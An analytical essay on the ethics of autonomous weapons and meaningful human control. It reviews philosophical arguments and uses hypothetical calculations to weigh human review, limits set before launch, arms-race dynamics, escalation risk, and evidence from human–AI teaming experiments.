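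Simpson and Müller require that the weapon expose the enemy's civilians to less risk than an all-human force would, and that the risk be as low as technology allows. They defend the first requirement with an example of 20 million people, each of whom has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so about 40 will die. One policy cuts the deaths to 11, but does so by making one million people five times as likely to die as before. Another removes the risk for half the population and halves it for the other half, which leaves 10 deaths. They consider the first policy unfair to the million and the second acceptable, because everybody becomes safer, though not equally. They compare autonomous weapons to the second policy because the attacker's soldiers escape the risk altogether and the enemy's civilians face less than before.

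A machine that makes fewer mistakes overall could still be unfair in the way Simpson and Müller want to avoid. If it more often mistakes farmers carrying long tools for riflemen, those farmers are like the unlucky million. Someone who accepts Simpson and Müller's reasoning should therefore ask how a weapon's errors are distributed among different groups, as well as how many there are.

Under their second condition, an army must keep a human supervisor who reduces the risk to civilians, but must let the machine work alone if the supervisor increases that risk. The condition also partly meets an objection from Sparrow. His *Robots and Respect*, which prompted the reply of the same name, criticises Arkin for thinking it enough that machines do better than people typically do. Sparrow considers that standard essentially consequentialist, because it judges actions by their results. Simpson and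 Müller avoid relying on total lives saved, and they require the safest feasible weapon as well as one that does better than human soldiers.

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2022) argues in *What's Wrong with Wanting a "Human in the Loop"?* that whether a weapon works better with a person in the loop is a question of fact. If it works better without one, she argues, its users will have "a very hard time justifying" the person's presence on grounds of safety. She thinks weapons are likely to work better without a person in two cases: ship defences that must react faster than people can, and swarms of hundreds of drones that continually share information. Her argument about safety is hard to fault, but it leaves open whether other grounds, such as dignity or responsibility, could justify keeping a person in the loop.

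Davidovic also doubts that the other grounds matter much. Suppose one operator attacks a man in enemy uniform who is approaching a base with a rocket launcher, and another draws a box on a map and tells a weapon to attack anyone in it who fits that description. She sees no moral difference between the two, as long as both operators have equally good information. That condition is hard to meet, because the second operator decides before anyone has entered the box. A man who picks up the launcher to surrender it would fit the description, but someone watching him might realise what he was doing.

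Lukas Filler argues in *Responsibility in Machine-Age Warfare* that rejecting military AI can be a form of moral evasion, a charge usually made against using it. A commander who rejects a more precise AI system for a slower or less discriminating human process may "accept foreseeable and avoidable harm for the sake of moral safety". But Filler also argues that using a system is ethical only if its users can reliably predict its behaviour, so a simpler weapon may be preferable to a more advanced one. Together, these positions favour AI only where commanders understand it well enough to foresee what it will do.

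### When a reviewer saves lives

A weapon can "work better" by destroying more targets or by killing fewer innocent people, and a human check may improve one result while making the other worse. In a hypothetical case, software nominates 1,000 targets, of which 900 are right and 100 are wrong. A careful reviewer spends ten minutes on each target, while a deferential reviewer spends twenty seconds and accepts nearly all of them.

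| | No review | Deferential review | Careful review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong strikes stopped | 0 | 10 | 80 |
| Right strikes blocked | 0 | 9 | 45 |
| Wrong strikes carried out | 100 | 90 | 20 |
| Right strikes carried out | 900 | 891 | 855 |
| Share of strikes that are wrong | 10% | 9.2% | 2.3% |
| Working time for one person | none | 5.6 hours | 167 hours |

Let *w* be the number of innocent lives lost in each wrong strike, *m* the number lost because a right strike does not happen, and *D* the number lost to delay. Careful review saves lives when

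80*w* > 45*m* + *D*.

For the deferential reviewer, the condition is 10*w* > 9*m* + *D*, where *D* is smaller because the review is quicker. If delay does no harm, careful review breaks even when *m* is about 1.78 times *w*, and deferential review when *m* is about 1.11 times *w*. Between those two ratios, careful review saves lives but deferential review leads to more deaths.

Suppose that each wrong strike kills three innocent people, each valid strike that review blocks leads to four deaths, and delay leads to 30 deaths under careful review and one under deferential review. Careful review then prevents 240 deaths, 30 more than it causes, while deferential review prevents 30 and causes 37. If each blocked valid strike leads to six deaths, careful review prevents 240 deaths but causes 300, so fewer people would die if the army dropped it.

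In practice, *m* is probably often low, because an army may find a launcher again an hour later, or the launcher may fire and hit nobody. But *m* could be very high for a launcher about to fire at a crowded apartment block, so a single rule for all targets is likely to be wrong for some of them.

These sums treat killing people and failing to save them as equally bad. The army does the killing in a wrong strike, whereas the enemy does it when a reviewer blocks a right strike. If killing is *k* times as bad as letting die, and the enemy also causes the deaths from delay, the condition becomes 80*kw* > 45*m* + *D*. In the example where each blocked strike leads to six deaths, careful review is worthwhile once *k* exceeds 1.25. Deferential review is worthwhile only once *k* exceeds 1.83, so even someone who thinks killing is considerably worse than letting die might see no point in a twenty-second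 check.

Two considerations limit what *k* can justify. An army has a special duty to protect its own citizens, so failing to save them is worse for an army than for a bystander. And if civilians walk into the target area during a long check, as in the launcher case, the army kills them itself, so the weight *k* applies to their deaths too.

### More targets, more mistakes

Suppose that before the army had the software, its staff could name only 100 targets in the same period, with the same 10% error rate. The army would have made 10 wrong strikes. With software and careful review it makes 20, even though the share of its strikes that are wrong has fallen from 10% to about 2.3%. The army could truthfully announce that its strikes had become about four times as accurate while it killed twice as many people by mistake.

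The extra strikes may be justified, because the army also carries out 855 right strikes instead of 90. If each of the ten additional wrong strikes kills three people, the 765 additional right strikes must save about one life for every 25 strikes to make up for those deaths. Right strikes kill bystanders too. If one civilian dies in every five right strikes, the additional ones kill 153 more people and must save about one life for every four strikes. This becomes harder as the list grows, because a staff that can name only 100 targets will probably choose the most important ones, so striking the targets added later would save fewer lives.

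The army could also use the software without expanding the list. With 100 nominated targets, a careful reviewer would stop eight of the ten wrong strikes and leave two. Civilians would then benefit from the greater accuracy, which the larger list otherwise offsets.

Time pressure pushes armies toward less careful review. One person needs 5.6 hours to check 1,000 targets deferentially, at twenty seconds each, and about 167 hours to check them carefully, at ten minutes each. Twenty-one officers could finish the careful review in a single eight-hour shift. It takes 161 more hours of work than the deferential review and stops 70 more wrong strikes, which is about 2.3 hours of an officer's time for each additional strike stopped. An army that calls careful review impossible may simply not have assigned enough people to it, although more staff will not help when a target disappears within minutes.

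### Whose lives count, and the option of not attacking

The calculation so far doesn't distinguish between soldiers and civilians. The political theorist Michael Walzer, whose view Olsthoorn discusses, holds that soldiers must accept some additional risk to spare civilians. In the case where each blocked strike leads to six deaths, suppose that everyone who dies because of the review is one of the army's own soldiers. If a soldier's life counts for half as much as a civilian's, the 300 deaths count as 150, and careful review is justified because it prevents 240. If the people who die are civilians in a town under rocket fire, the 300 deaths count in full. Deaths that result from human control are therefore easier to justify when they fall on an army's soldiers than when they fall on civilians.

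Others would put an army's own soldiers ahead of the enemy's civilians. Simpson and Müller reject that priority but note that it would make autonomous weapons easier to justify. In an air war, it can put civilians at greater risk. According to Olsthoorn, the 1999 Kosovo war killed about 500 civilians and no NATO soldiers, and the ethicist Martin Cook observed that NATO's bombing would have been more precise if its aircraft had flown lower, at greater risk to their crews. But Olsthoorn also warns that if a drone can fly low without endangering anyone aboard, an army that insists on sending a pilot may increase the danger to local people merely to prove its courage.

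Comparing two ways of carrying out an attack also leaves out the option of not attacking. Drones may kill fewer bystanders than crewed aircraft on the same mission, but Olsthoorn notes that states have used them in places such as Pakistan and Yemen, where sending crewed aircraft was not an option. Those strikes killed more civilians than using no force would have. The same could happen with autonomous weapons. In the launcher case, the machine kills two civilians and the supervised operation kills twelve, so an army that uses the machine to launch more than six times as many operations, because each kills fewer civilians, will kill more civilians in total.

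Ethik und Militär (2014) reports that Arkin himself lists a lower threshold for going to war among the ethical objections to autonomous weapons. Simpson and Müller call the objection serious. Riesen replies on the Blog of the APA that the same objection applies to anything that makes fighting safer, including remotely piloted drones, and that nobody has shown that autonomous weapons would have a larger effect. Easier intervention could also save lives, for instance if a state that would never send troops to help an invaded country sent machines instead.

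Riesen's first reply limits how far the objection supports human control. A supervisor at a desk is away from the fighting, so requiring one does not restore the fear of casualties that might discourage a government from going to war. Human review could still restrain force by limiting how many attacks an army can carry out, but that helps people only if most of the attacks given up were not worth making.

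### If the enemy drops control first

Some supporters of autonomous weapons would accept all these doubts but still argue that an army cannot safely keep human control if its enemy has dropped it. A simple game, again with invented numbers, illustrates this argument. Two rivals each decide whether to keep or drop human control, and the scores measure their security, with the defender's score listed first.

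| | Rival keeps control | Rival drops control |
|---|---|---|
| Defender keeps control | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| Defender drops control | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

The defender and the rival each gain a point by dropping control, whatever the other does. Both therefore drop it and score two, although both would have scored three if they had kept it. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Filler describes similar pressure in the US military, where fear of China's investment in AI leads people to treat speed as necessary for survival. This fear could lead the military to field systems before anyone fully understands their limits.

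The result depends on the assumption that dropping control brings an advantage. If enemies can easily deceive unsupervised weapons, a side that drops control alone might score 2.5 instead of 4. Each side would then prefer to keep control as long as it trusted the other to do the same, and inspections or openness might help build that trust.

The game is about what is prudent, and showing what is right takes a further argument. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* supplies part of one. States owe their citizens protection, so leaving them vulnerable is "its own kind of moral failure". But the article denies that an adversary's willingness to cause unjust harm permits a state to do the same. If unsupervised weapons would kill more civilians in the enemy's towns, those civilians keep their moral protection even when their government has dropped control of its own weapons.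 By contrast, the objection that dropping control would start an arms race is much weaker once the rival has started one.

A defender must answer an enemy's autonomous attacks with its own only if no less objectionable means would protect its people as well, and such means often exist. An army under attack from autonomous drones needs interceptors that react at the drones' speed, but it can let those fire at drones without letting other weapons choose which people to kill. Sauer, who belongs to a group that co-founded the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, sees no humanitarian objection to automatic defence against incoming munitions. The case is harder if the enemy's autonomous attacks are so effective that interception fails and only equally fast counterattacks would stop them. The defender might then be justified in using autonomous counterattacks, at least against military targets in areas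 without civilians.

Rivals can also try to escape the dilemma by agreement. Simpson and Müller cite the 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel landmines as evidence that states can give up a useful weapon. That example is weaker now that Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states have left the treaty over the threat from Russia. Submarines are a worse precedent. After German submarines devastated British merchant shipping in the First World War, Britain tried to ban submarine warfare and failed. A 1936 agreement required attackers to ensure the safety of a merchant ship's crew and passengers before sinking it, but both Germany and the United States waged unrestricted submarine warfare in the Second World War.

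Autonomy may be harder to restrict than landmines. Sauer argues that armies could find partial substitutes for landmines, whereas they expect autonomy to improve almost every kind of weapon. An inspector also can't tell by looking at a weapon how much it depends on a person, since the difference may lie in its software. Each side would therefore find it hard to know whether the other had given up autonomy.

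### Escalation at machine speed

The score of two for a world in which both sides give up human control may be too high. Sauer compares such a world to financial markets, where trading programs sometimes react to one another in ways nobody intended and cause a crash. Regulators can limit the damage to a market, but no comparable authority could stop two armies whose weapons had begun firing at each other. People might learn that a war had started only after the first exchanges of fire.

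He cites a RAND Corporation wargame in which players set their forces to fully automatic to show resolve. In one case, the machines met a situation nobody had anticipated and used force that the people in charge had not intended. A wargame can show that such an accident is conceivable and how it might happen, but one case is little evidence of how often it would happen in a real crisis.

Sauer's main example of a person preventing escalation is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer on watch in 1983 when a satellite warning system reported several American nuclear missiles. Petrov judged the report a false alarm, partly because he wondered about the nature of the supposed attack and did not fully trust the system. A machine following its instructions might have passed on the warning. But the crew of the Vincennes also controlled a sophisticated warning system, and they shot down an airliner.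 The two cases show that human judgment can stop a disaster or cause one, and that a supervisor is more useful with time to think and reason to doubt the machine.

Faster attacks leave people less time to notice mistakes. In 2019 the US Air Force's chief of staff presented a simulated attack on an enemy ship in which machines passed the target from satellite to aircraft to destroyer, and a person decided only whether to fire the missile. Removing that decision would make the attack slightly faster, but it would also remove the last person who could notice an error in the satellite's data.

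The risk of accidental war can change which choice is better in the game. Let *p* be the chance that two unsupervised forces start such a war, and *L* the number of points each side would lose in it. Each side then scores 2 − *pL* when both have dropped control, while a defender who keeps control still scores one. Keeping control becomes the better reply once *pL* exceeds one. If the chance is 1%, each side's loss must be more than 100 points, on a scale where mutual control is worth three. A war between nuclear powers could well be that damaging, but a border clash probably would not be.

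The calculation of lives should include the same risk. When each blocked strike leads to six deaths, careful review of 1,000 targets causes 60 more deaths than it prevents. But if the review also removes a one-in-a-thousand chance of a war that would kill more than 60,000 people, it saves lives on average. Nobody knows the real probability, and it surely varies. It is probably negligible when an army fights a militia without autonomous weapons, and much higher when two major powers' forces face each other during a crisis. Arguments from lives saved are therefore least reliable for wars between major powers, where armies most want speed.

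Human approval of attacks would not remove every danger of this kind. Sauer describes Sea Hunter, an autonomous American vessel designed to follow submarines, which might one day help track those carrying nuclear missiles. A country that feared losing its submarines might feel pressure to use their missiles early, even if the vessel following them never fired. Restricting tracking would address that fear better than requiring human approval of attacks.

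Sauer generally opposes autonomous attacks on people, but he accepts an exception. If more missiles are approaching a ship than its crew can handle, he thinks it is acceptable for the crew to rely on autonomous defensive fire to survive, even if this might endanger the pilots of attacking aircraft.

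## Whether human control is enough

A ship's crew that relies on automatic fire against incoming missiles decides when to switch the guns on and what they may shoot at, but it does not approve any of the shots. If that counts as control, armies could keep control of very fast weapons without slowing them down. If it doesn't, armies that used weapons this way would have given up control, even if they still claimed to have it.

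### What a controlled system must respond to

Several writers on control start from a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. Fischer and Ravizza hold that people are responsible for an act if the process that led to it was their own and could have responded to good reasons against it. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see that a stranger in the street needs help but be unable to go out, so they cannot respond to a good reason. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because they chose to rely on the coin.

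*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) extends this theory from one person's mind to a whole system of people and machines. Under its tracking condition, the system's behavior must vary with the human moral reasons that matter in the situation and with the facts behind those reasons. For example, the system would detect children at the target and hold back, and it would not report children if there were none. Under its tracing condition, at least one person who designs or uses the system must understand what it can do and that others may fairly blame them for its effects.

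Tracking is a stricter requirement than accuracy. Researchers trained a program to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, and it did well only because most of the wolves stood on snow. It would have classified a husky on snow as a wolf. A targeting program could pass its tests in the same way if every rocket launcher in its training pictures stood on sand, and people might not notice until the army used it in green terrain.

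Tracing can fail even when nobody intends to misuse the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know exactly what a weapon cannot do but leave responsibility for its use to the commanders. The commanders accept that responsibility but have had too little training and overestimate the weapon. No one has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility, so a wrongful death falls into a responsibility gap. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore doubt that an army can secure control merely by following its existing targeting procedures. A general might follow a rule that requires considering whether the enemy could tamper with a drone's software, yet be unable to judge this. However, they do not share Asaro's view that someone must decide on each attack shortly before it happens.

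Wood objects that tracking asks too much. In one version of his example, a thermostat adjusts the heating to how warm he feels. One day he wears a thick sweater, so the thermostat cools the room, and a visiting colleague with a medical condition may fall ill. The thermostat has not responded to the moral reason for keeping the room warm. In Wood's view, he still controls it and is at fault for forgetting about his colleague. Similarly, someone who fires a gun blindly into the air controls the gun but uses it with gross negligence. Wood adds that nothing in international law requires weapons to respond to reasons.

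Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also accept that a controlled system can do wrong, so the disagreement is smaller than it looks. The remaining question is what control requires. If it requires only that a competent person set up the machine, armies can achieve it fairly easily, but we can infer little from it about whether the attack was right. We could infer much more if control required the machine to respond to the reasons that matter, but a machine that could do this in a crowded town would need much of the judgment that critics say machines lack.

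### Deciding before launch

Wood's own account of control relies on limits set before launch. He describes an anti-tank weapon that finds targets by radar, engine noise and vibrations in the ground. It can tell tanks from cars, but not from bulldozers or large farm machines. Its users can keep it away from building sites, or release it over farmland only at night, when the farmers are at home but enemy tanks may still be in the fields. They can also require several sensors to agree before it attacks, program it never to strike anything bearing certain markings, and set it to switch itself off after an hour. Using Sean Welsh's terms, Wood argues that people must set the rules (the "policy loop") but need not take part when the weapon carries them out (the "firing loop").

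These limits amount to control only if users know the weapon well enough to predict what it will do, so Wood excludes weapons that keep learning after release. He also assumes that armies act in good faith. That is a large assumption, because nothing in the method stops a commander from setting very loose limits.

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Devitt (2023) proposes recording such decisions in an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they would want if they could no longer decide. A commander's directive would describe the weapon, the terrain and weather it can handle, the missions it may carry out, the commander's tolerance for risk, and who is responsible for each function. Before signing, the commander would work through simulations with lawyers and engineers. In these, they would slow down a cyber defence that reacts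 too fast for people to follow, and speed up a long, tedious undersea patrol, so that they could examine each decision at a human pace.

Patients have used advance care directives since the 1970s but, as Devitt acknowledges, much evidence suggests that they often fail to produce the outcomes that matter. Clinical conditions change rapidly, and few conversations about future care go deep enough to cover what eventually happens. Devitt replies that an army can restrict a machine to a few functions, and that the machine will keep to what the commander authorised. This makes the machine more predictable, but it doesn't help when the situation has changed and the authorisation no longer fits.

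The medical comparison also has a moral limit, because patients sign directives about their own bodies, while the people near a target have not agreed to anything. A directive can therefore show that a commander thought carefully and should answer for the result, but it does not make putting those people at risk permissible. Devitt also argues that a commander whose staff supplied only part of the relevant information could not be fully responsible, just as misleading information undermines a patient's directive.

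Davidovic also defends deciding in advance, because she sees no moral difference between picking out one man and defining a class of targets within a box on a map. Navies already partly do this. Aegis, an American ship-defence system in use since the 1970s, can engage more than 100 targets at once. Its commander chooses settings that give it more autonomy against some kinds of threat and require a person's involvement for others.

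### Whether limits avoid the loss of capability

The information used to set a weapon's patrol area gets older while the weapon patrols. In a hypothetical example, a weapon finds one enemy tank every two hours. The chance that it strikes a bulldozer by mistake is 1% in the first hour after the commander checks the area and rises by one percentage point each hour, reaching 12% in the twelfth.

| | One 12-hour patrol | One 3-hour patrol | Four 3-hour patrols, each after a new check |
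|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks destroyed | 6 | 1.5 | 6 |
| Expected mistaken strikes | 0.78 | 0.06 | 0.24 |
| Mistaken strikes per tank | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.04 |

A three-hour limit cuts mistakes per tank destroyed by more than two-thirds, but the army destroys only a quarter as many tanks. It can destroy the rest by checking the area again every three hours, which takes staff and requires the weapon to return or keep a radio link. Limits set before launch therefore avoid delaying each attack, but they still lead to some missed targets or extra work. The amount depends on how quickly the information about the area gets out of date. It may stay accurate all day at sea or in an empty desert, where a tight time limit would achieve little, but be useless within minutes in a town.

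Loose limits can also make a weapon sound controlled when it is not. An article in the magazine Providence gives the example of the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile in service since 1991. The pilot identifies a hostile aircraft and fires. The missile then flies to a set volume of air, finds the aircraft with its own radar and works out how to intercept it. Whether the pilot is in the loop depends on whether the loop includes the decision to fire or only the missile's choice of course. An army could use the same ambiguity to call a weapon's week-long patrol over a city "human-controlled" because an officer ordered it. A more useful test is whether the person who used the weapon could have foreseen roughly what it would attack, as the pilot could and the officer could not.

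Limits that pass this test answer only some of the moral objections to autonomous weapons. They largely meet Sparrow's demand that someone be responsible for the deaths, since the officer foresaw the risk and accepted it. They also ensure that a person had a reason for the attack. But they would not satisfy Asaro, who wants a person to judge each case. Nor do they preserve the chance to hold fire out of mercy, which Leveringhaus values, because the officer never sees the people the weapon kills. Limits set before launch can therefore greatly reduce the trade-off between control and capability for someone concerned mainly with responsibility, but someone who agrees with Asaro would object that the army has kept the capability by giving up the kind of control that mattered.

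### When the recommendation comes first

Wood is more worried about decision-support systems than about autonomous weapons. Someone who releases the anti-tank weapon has to think beforehand about what to attack and who else might be nearby. Wood calls the weapon "will-extending" because it carries out what a person has already decided. A decision-support system often makes its recommendation before the person has formed a view, which can influence all their later thinking. If the person defers to it, Wood calls the system "will-offloading" and says that the person is not meaningfully controlling anything, even while approving every strike. An officer in the loop who defers to such a system can therefore have less control than an officer off the loop who decided what to attack before releasing an autonomous weapon.

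This difference depends heavily on how people use the systems, though Wood treats it as a difference in kind. An officer can draw a box on a map without much thought, or let another program suggest where to draw it. An analyst can start with a question about a particular road and use a program to search the video for answers. Wood accepts that not all decision-support systems are will-offloading, and that design and training can make a large difference. He also notes that some philosophers defend deferring to highly reliable systems. Deferring might lead to fewer mistakes, but an officer who defers is judging the program's record, not the person it has marked for attack.

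### Whether people can keep control of AI

Putting a person into the process is not enough. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* notes that a person's involvement does not guarantee effective supervision, particularly of systems that work far faster and at a far larger scale than people can. In *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*, Schwarz also uses Fischer and Ravizza's theory, but doubts that people can meet its conditions when AI helps to select targets.

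She argues that people usually reason quickly and automatically, fitting fragments of information into a familiar story and ignoring missing evidence. Slower deliberation can correct this quick reasoning, but people are less likely to deliberate when a system is fast and highly autonomous. Experience might teach an operator when to distrust a program, but frequent software updates make it hard to learn reliably how the program behaves.

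Operators also know less about a program than about a colleague. Someone who receives an order usually knows something about the commander's training and prejudices, and can challenge an order that seems to single out people with darker skin. Software can have a similar bias. Schwarz cites studies in which the AI in driverless cars identified darker-skinned pedestrians less reliably. An operator who sees only a recommendation may be unable to notice such a bias, and may have no time to look for one if the system produces results in seconds.

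Schwarz also rejects the idea that AI is a neutral tool that serves its user's purposes. A system built to quickly find targets encourages its users to act rather than deliberate. For example, an officer looking at a ranked list of buildings may ask which to attack first but never whether to attack at all. She fears that people who work this way for long enough will lose the skill of making moral decisions in war.

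These problems do not affect every use equally. Staff who have a week to study an ammunition depot have time to deliberate. Testing can reveal a bias that no single operator would notice. Setting limits before launch lets people do the hard thinking when they are able to, although it doesn't help if nobody understands the program. Schwarz doubts that control can be morally adequate, but she still finds it useful as a legal concept because it secures a minimum of human involvement. If she is right, armies have a reason to avoid systems that people cannot control. Removing the person would not solve the problem, because the attack would still depend on the same opaque program.

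### Operators who learn to agree

Davidovic describes a problem that can arise even when operators have plenty of time and the program can explain its results. Armies test a weapon together with the people who will operate it, and if they perform badly together, developers often change the screen or the training. In her example, a program correctly identifies legitimate targets, but the testers distrust it whenever a target is next to something that only looks like a school bus. The developers remove the misleading information, and the testers then accept the correct identifications. Davidovic questions how meaningful an operator's control can be after developers have adjusted the system to make agreement easier.

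Removing a misleading detail is not wrong in itself and may prevent mistakes. The danger comes when developers measure success by the total number of mistakes. Suppose that, in a test of 1,000 recommendations, 980 are correct and 20 are wrong. With the original screen, operators reject 100 correct recommendations and accept five wrong ones, for a total of 105 mistakes. With a new screen that encourages agreement, they reject only ten correct recommendations but accept 15 wrong ones, for a total of 25. The new screen looks about four times better by this measure, but the number of wrong strikes has tripled.

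An army can guard against this by counting wrongly rejected targets and wrong strikes separately. It can also plant errors in tests and exercises to see whether operators catch them. If operators rarely do, their approval offers little protection. Davidovic concludes that "pretend human control" distracts people from other remedies, including not using AI at all for some purposes, such as weapons that would use facial recognition to kill.

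### People who take directions from machines

The strategist Paul Scharre has compared teams of people and machines to a centaur, which has a human head and torso and a horse's body. In *Minotaurs, Not Centaurs*, Sparrow and Henschke (2023) consider it more likely that future teams will resemble the minotaur, which has a bull's head and a human body, with people under the control, supervision or command of AI. According to Monash University's summary, *Cyborg soldiers of the future*, they reason that AI is better at the mental tasks of war than robots are at the physical ones. An army might therefore let software make the plans and send people to do the physical work.

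Such an army could comply with a rule requiring human approval for each attack, because a person could fire every shot, even if the soldier went wherever an earpiece directed and shot whoever appeared in a red outline. Soldiers already follow orders without knowing the reasons, but the officer who gives an order can explain it and answer for it. Soldiers could refuse the machine's directions, as they can refuse an unlawful order, but that power is no substitute for such an officer if nobody understands the plan. Sparrow and Henschke's prediction depends on robots remaining worse than people at physical tasks, which may not last.

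In *Loyal Wingmen, Artificial Intelligence, and Cognitive Enhancement*, Enemark considers a fighter pilot who supervises up to five armed drones flying nearby. Being close avoids the delay of a satellite link to a distant operator, which can last a few seconds, long enough for a civilian to enter the target area. But a pilot in combat may not notice that the drones have listed a civilian aircraft as a target. If each of five drones proposed a target every 30 seconds, the pilot would have six seconds to review each target and no time left to fly. Enemark argues that such pilots may trust the AI because they have no alternative, and that this forced trust makes their control less meaningful.

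An air force could slow the AI to the pilot's pace, but it would give up some of the speed it wanted against an enemy. Some military researchers would rather speed up the pilot, with a device that carries signals directly between brain and machine. A RAND study that Enemark discusses suggested such devices might become the only way for people to keep pace. Enemark warns that a pilot who receives the AI's output directly in the brain may stop experiencing it as something separate that they could override. An enemy might also kill captured pilots for fear that their implants could still summon a drone. These dangers are as speculative as the devices. Enemark recommends using only drones that pilots can meaningfully control without such devices, which could mean fewer drones for each pilot or slower attacks.

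### Guilt without control

In *Crimes of dispassion*, Schwarz and Neil Renic describe the danger of systematic killing. That danger can remain even if a person approves each attack, because the approvals can become part of the routine. An officer who accepts the hundredth target of the day may feel less than someone who had to find and choose it.

Alexander (2025), a US Navy officer, doubts in *Conscientious Centaurs* that operators will stay so detached. He points to bomb-disposal teams in Iraq and Afghanistan who named their robots and sometimes held funeral-like rituals when they lost one. He also cites the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who, through no fault of his own, kills a child who runs into the road. The driver will probably blame himself, and people might think less of him if he felt nothing. Alexander expects some operators to feel similar guilt when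 an autonomous weapon kills civilians, even though they did not choose the target. For some, it may cause moral injury, a lasting harm to a person's conscience.

Alexander has no data on people who operate autonomous weapons and relies partly on research into drone crews. One study he cites found no significant difference in mental-health diagnoses between drone pilots and pilots of crewed aircraft. This counts against the idea that distance always protects people, but drone pilots choose when to fire, so their distress may have a different cause from that of people who operate autonomous weapons. Some operators could become detached while others suffer, or the same person could be detached at the time and feel guilty years later.

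An operator's guilt is poor evidence of control, just as the lorry driver's remorse does not show that he could have stopped in time. An army could leave operators with the guilt and the blame for attacks that they had little power to prevent. Devitt uses the term "cooked apples" for sane, well-meaning soldiers who take the blame although their small role in the system left them without the understanding or power to be responsible. A responsibility gap therefore remains if the only person who feels responsible never had a real chance to prevent the harm.

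### What perfect control leaves open

An attack can be wrong even if the officer in charge understands the program completely, has all the time needed, can stop the attack at any moment and is ready to answer for the result. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of a commander who knows that a weapon cannot comply with the laws of war and uses it anyway to gain an advantage. They consider this weapon under meaningful human control, because it does what the commander wants for the commander's own reasons. That control makes the commander's guilt clear, but it does not make the attack more acceptable. Wood similarly accepts that other moral and legal principles can rule out a weapon that is fully under control.

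A military can keep its weapons under human control and still fight an unjust war. A government that invades its neighbour to take land has no right to kill the defenders, however well it controls its weapons. Philosophers disagree about whether soldiers who obey the rules in such a war do wrong themselves.

The targets must also be lawful. An operator can have full control of a missile and still use it to attack an ambulance unlawfully. When people define a class of targets in advance, the definition itself can be unlawful, however reliably the weapon applies it. For example, "men carrying long objects near the road" would include farmers carrying tools.

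Proportionality requires a judgment that human control makes possible but doesn't guarantee. An officer may know that destroying one rocket launcher will kill 30 people in the next building, and order the attack anyway. For an autonomous weapon, the officer must judge in advance whether the expected harm would be excessive, and the answer can change during the weapon's patrol. An attack that was proportionate at noon, when the launcher was about to fire, may no longer be by evening if its crew has run out of rockets.

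Finally, the army must have tested the system. Testing overlaps with control, since nobody can reliably foresee what an untested weapon will do. Article 36 of the first additional protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon in some or all circumstances. Devitt describes Australia's procedures, which also include software checks, reliability tests, and training for the weapon's users. But good test results may not carry over to the battlefield. Devitt imagines a sensor that is 95% confident it has found an enemy truck when the enemy has only put out cardboard cut-outs of wheels. A software update can also make earlier results unreliable, so the army must retest the system before its officers can claim to understand it.

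## Experiments on people and machines deciding together

Testing a weapon together with its operators can show how much the operators contribute. People who want less human control often assume that a human check lowers performance, while those who want more assume that it catches the machine's errors. A reviewer can catch errors and still lower performance overall. Researchers have tested both assumptions, mostly with civilians doing tasks far removed from war.

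### Whether a person makes a good machine worse

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The first difference was 0.64 and the second 0.23, measured in Hedges' *g*, which is the difference between two average scores divided by the typical spread of scores. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

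The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI performed better alone. The combination outperformed both by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 when the AI was better. In more than 95% of these systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, much as an officer does with a proposed target.

In one of the pooled experiments, people did different tasks with the same screen and an equally accurate AI. The table shows the percentage of correct answers in two of those tasks.

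| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73 | 55 | 69 |
| Identifying birds | 73 | 81 | 90 |

In the hotel task, people who overruled the AI introduced four more errors per hundred answers than they corrected. In the bird task, they corrected 17 more per hundred than they introduced, so they must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to trust it. If they are right, human review is most useful for the parts of targeting that people still do better than the machine, and most harmful where the machine now does better.

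Most of those AI systems are now outdated. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the comparison for generative AI, using AI agents to find the studies and extract the numbers. By 26 October 2026 the agents had collected 1,955 results from 420 papers. People with AI scored 0.53 above people alone. Only 171 results also covered the AI working alone, and in those, people with AI scored 0.35 below whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The margins of error overlap with those from 2024, so it is not yet clear whether the loss has grown. The agents accepted only peer-reviewed papers, which take time to appear, so probably few of the results involve the newest models. If the earlier pattern holds, better models will make the loss larger, because people will more often perform worse than the AI.

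These averages are a weak basis for deciding whether to keep a reviewer, because results vary so much between experiments that an average predicts little about any particular use. The averages also generally count every mistake equally, so a reviewer who lowers accuracy may still save lives by preventing the deadliest mistakes.

### Speed and errors in Air Force trials

The US Air Force has run a series of trials in Las Vegas called DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming. Software developers build AI tools for battle managers, the staff who direct aircraft and weapons, and the Air Force then compares the results with the staff's unaided work. According to the news site Breaking Defense, AI tools in the first trial let people handle twice as many problems and produce three times as many valid solutions. An Air Force colonel said the machines made errors about as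 often as people did.

In the second trial, staff and AI tools matched weapons to targets. Staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the AI tools produced ten in about eight seconds, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that not all of the AI plans would have worked. Henley's official account, *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed, accuracy*, said the software was about as accurate as people. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* reported that a general involved in the work was more measured than the press release.

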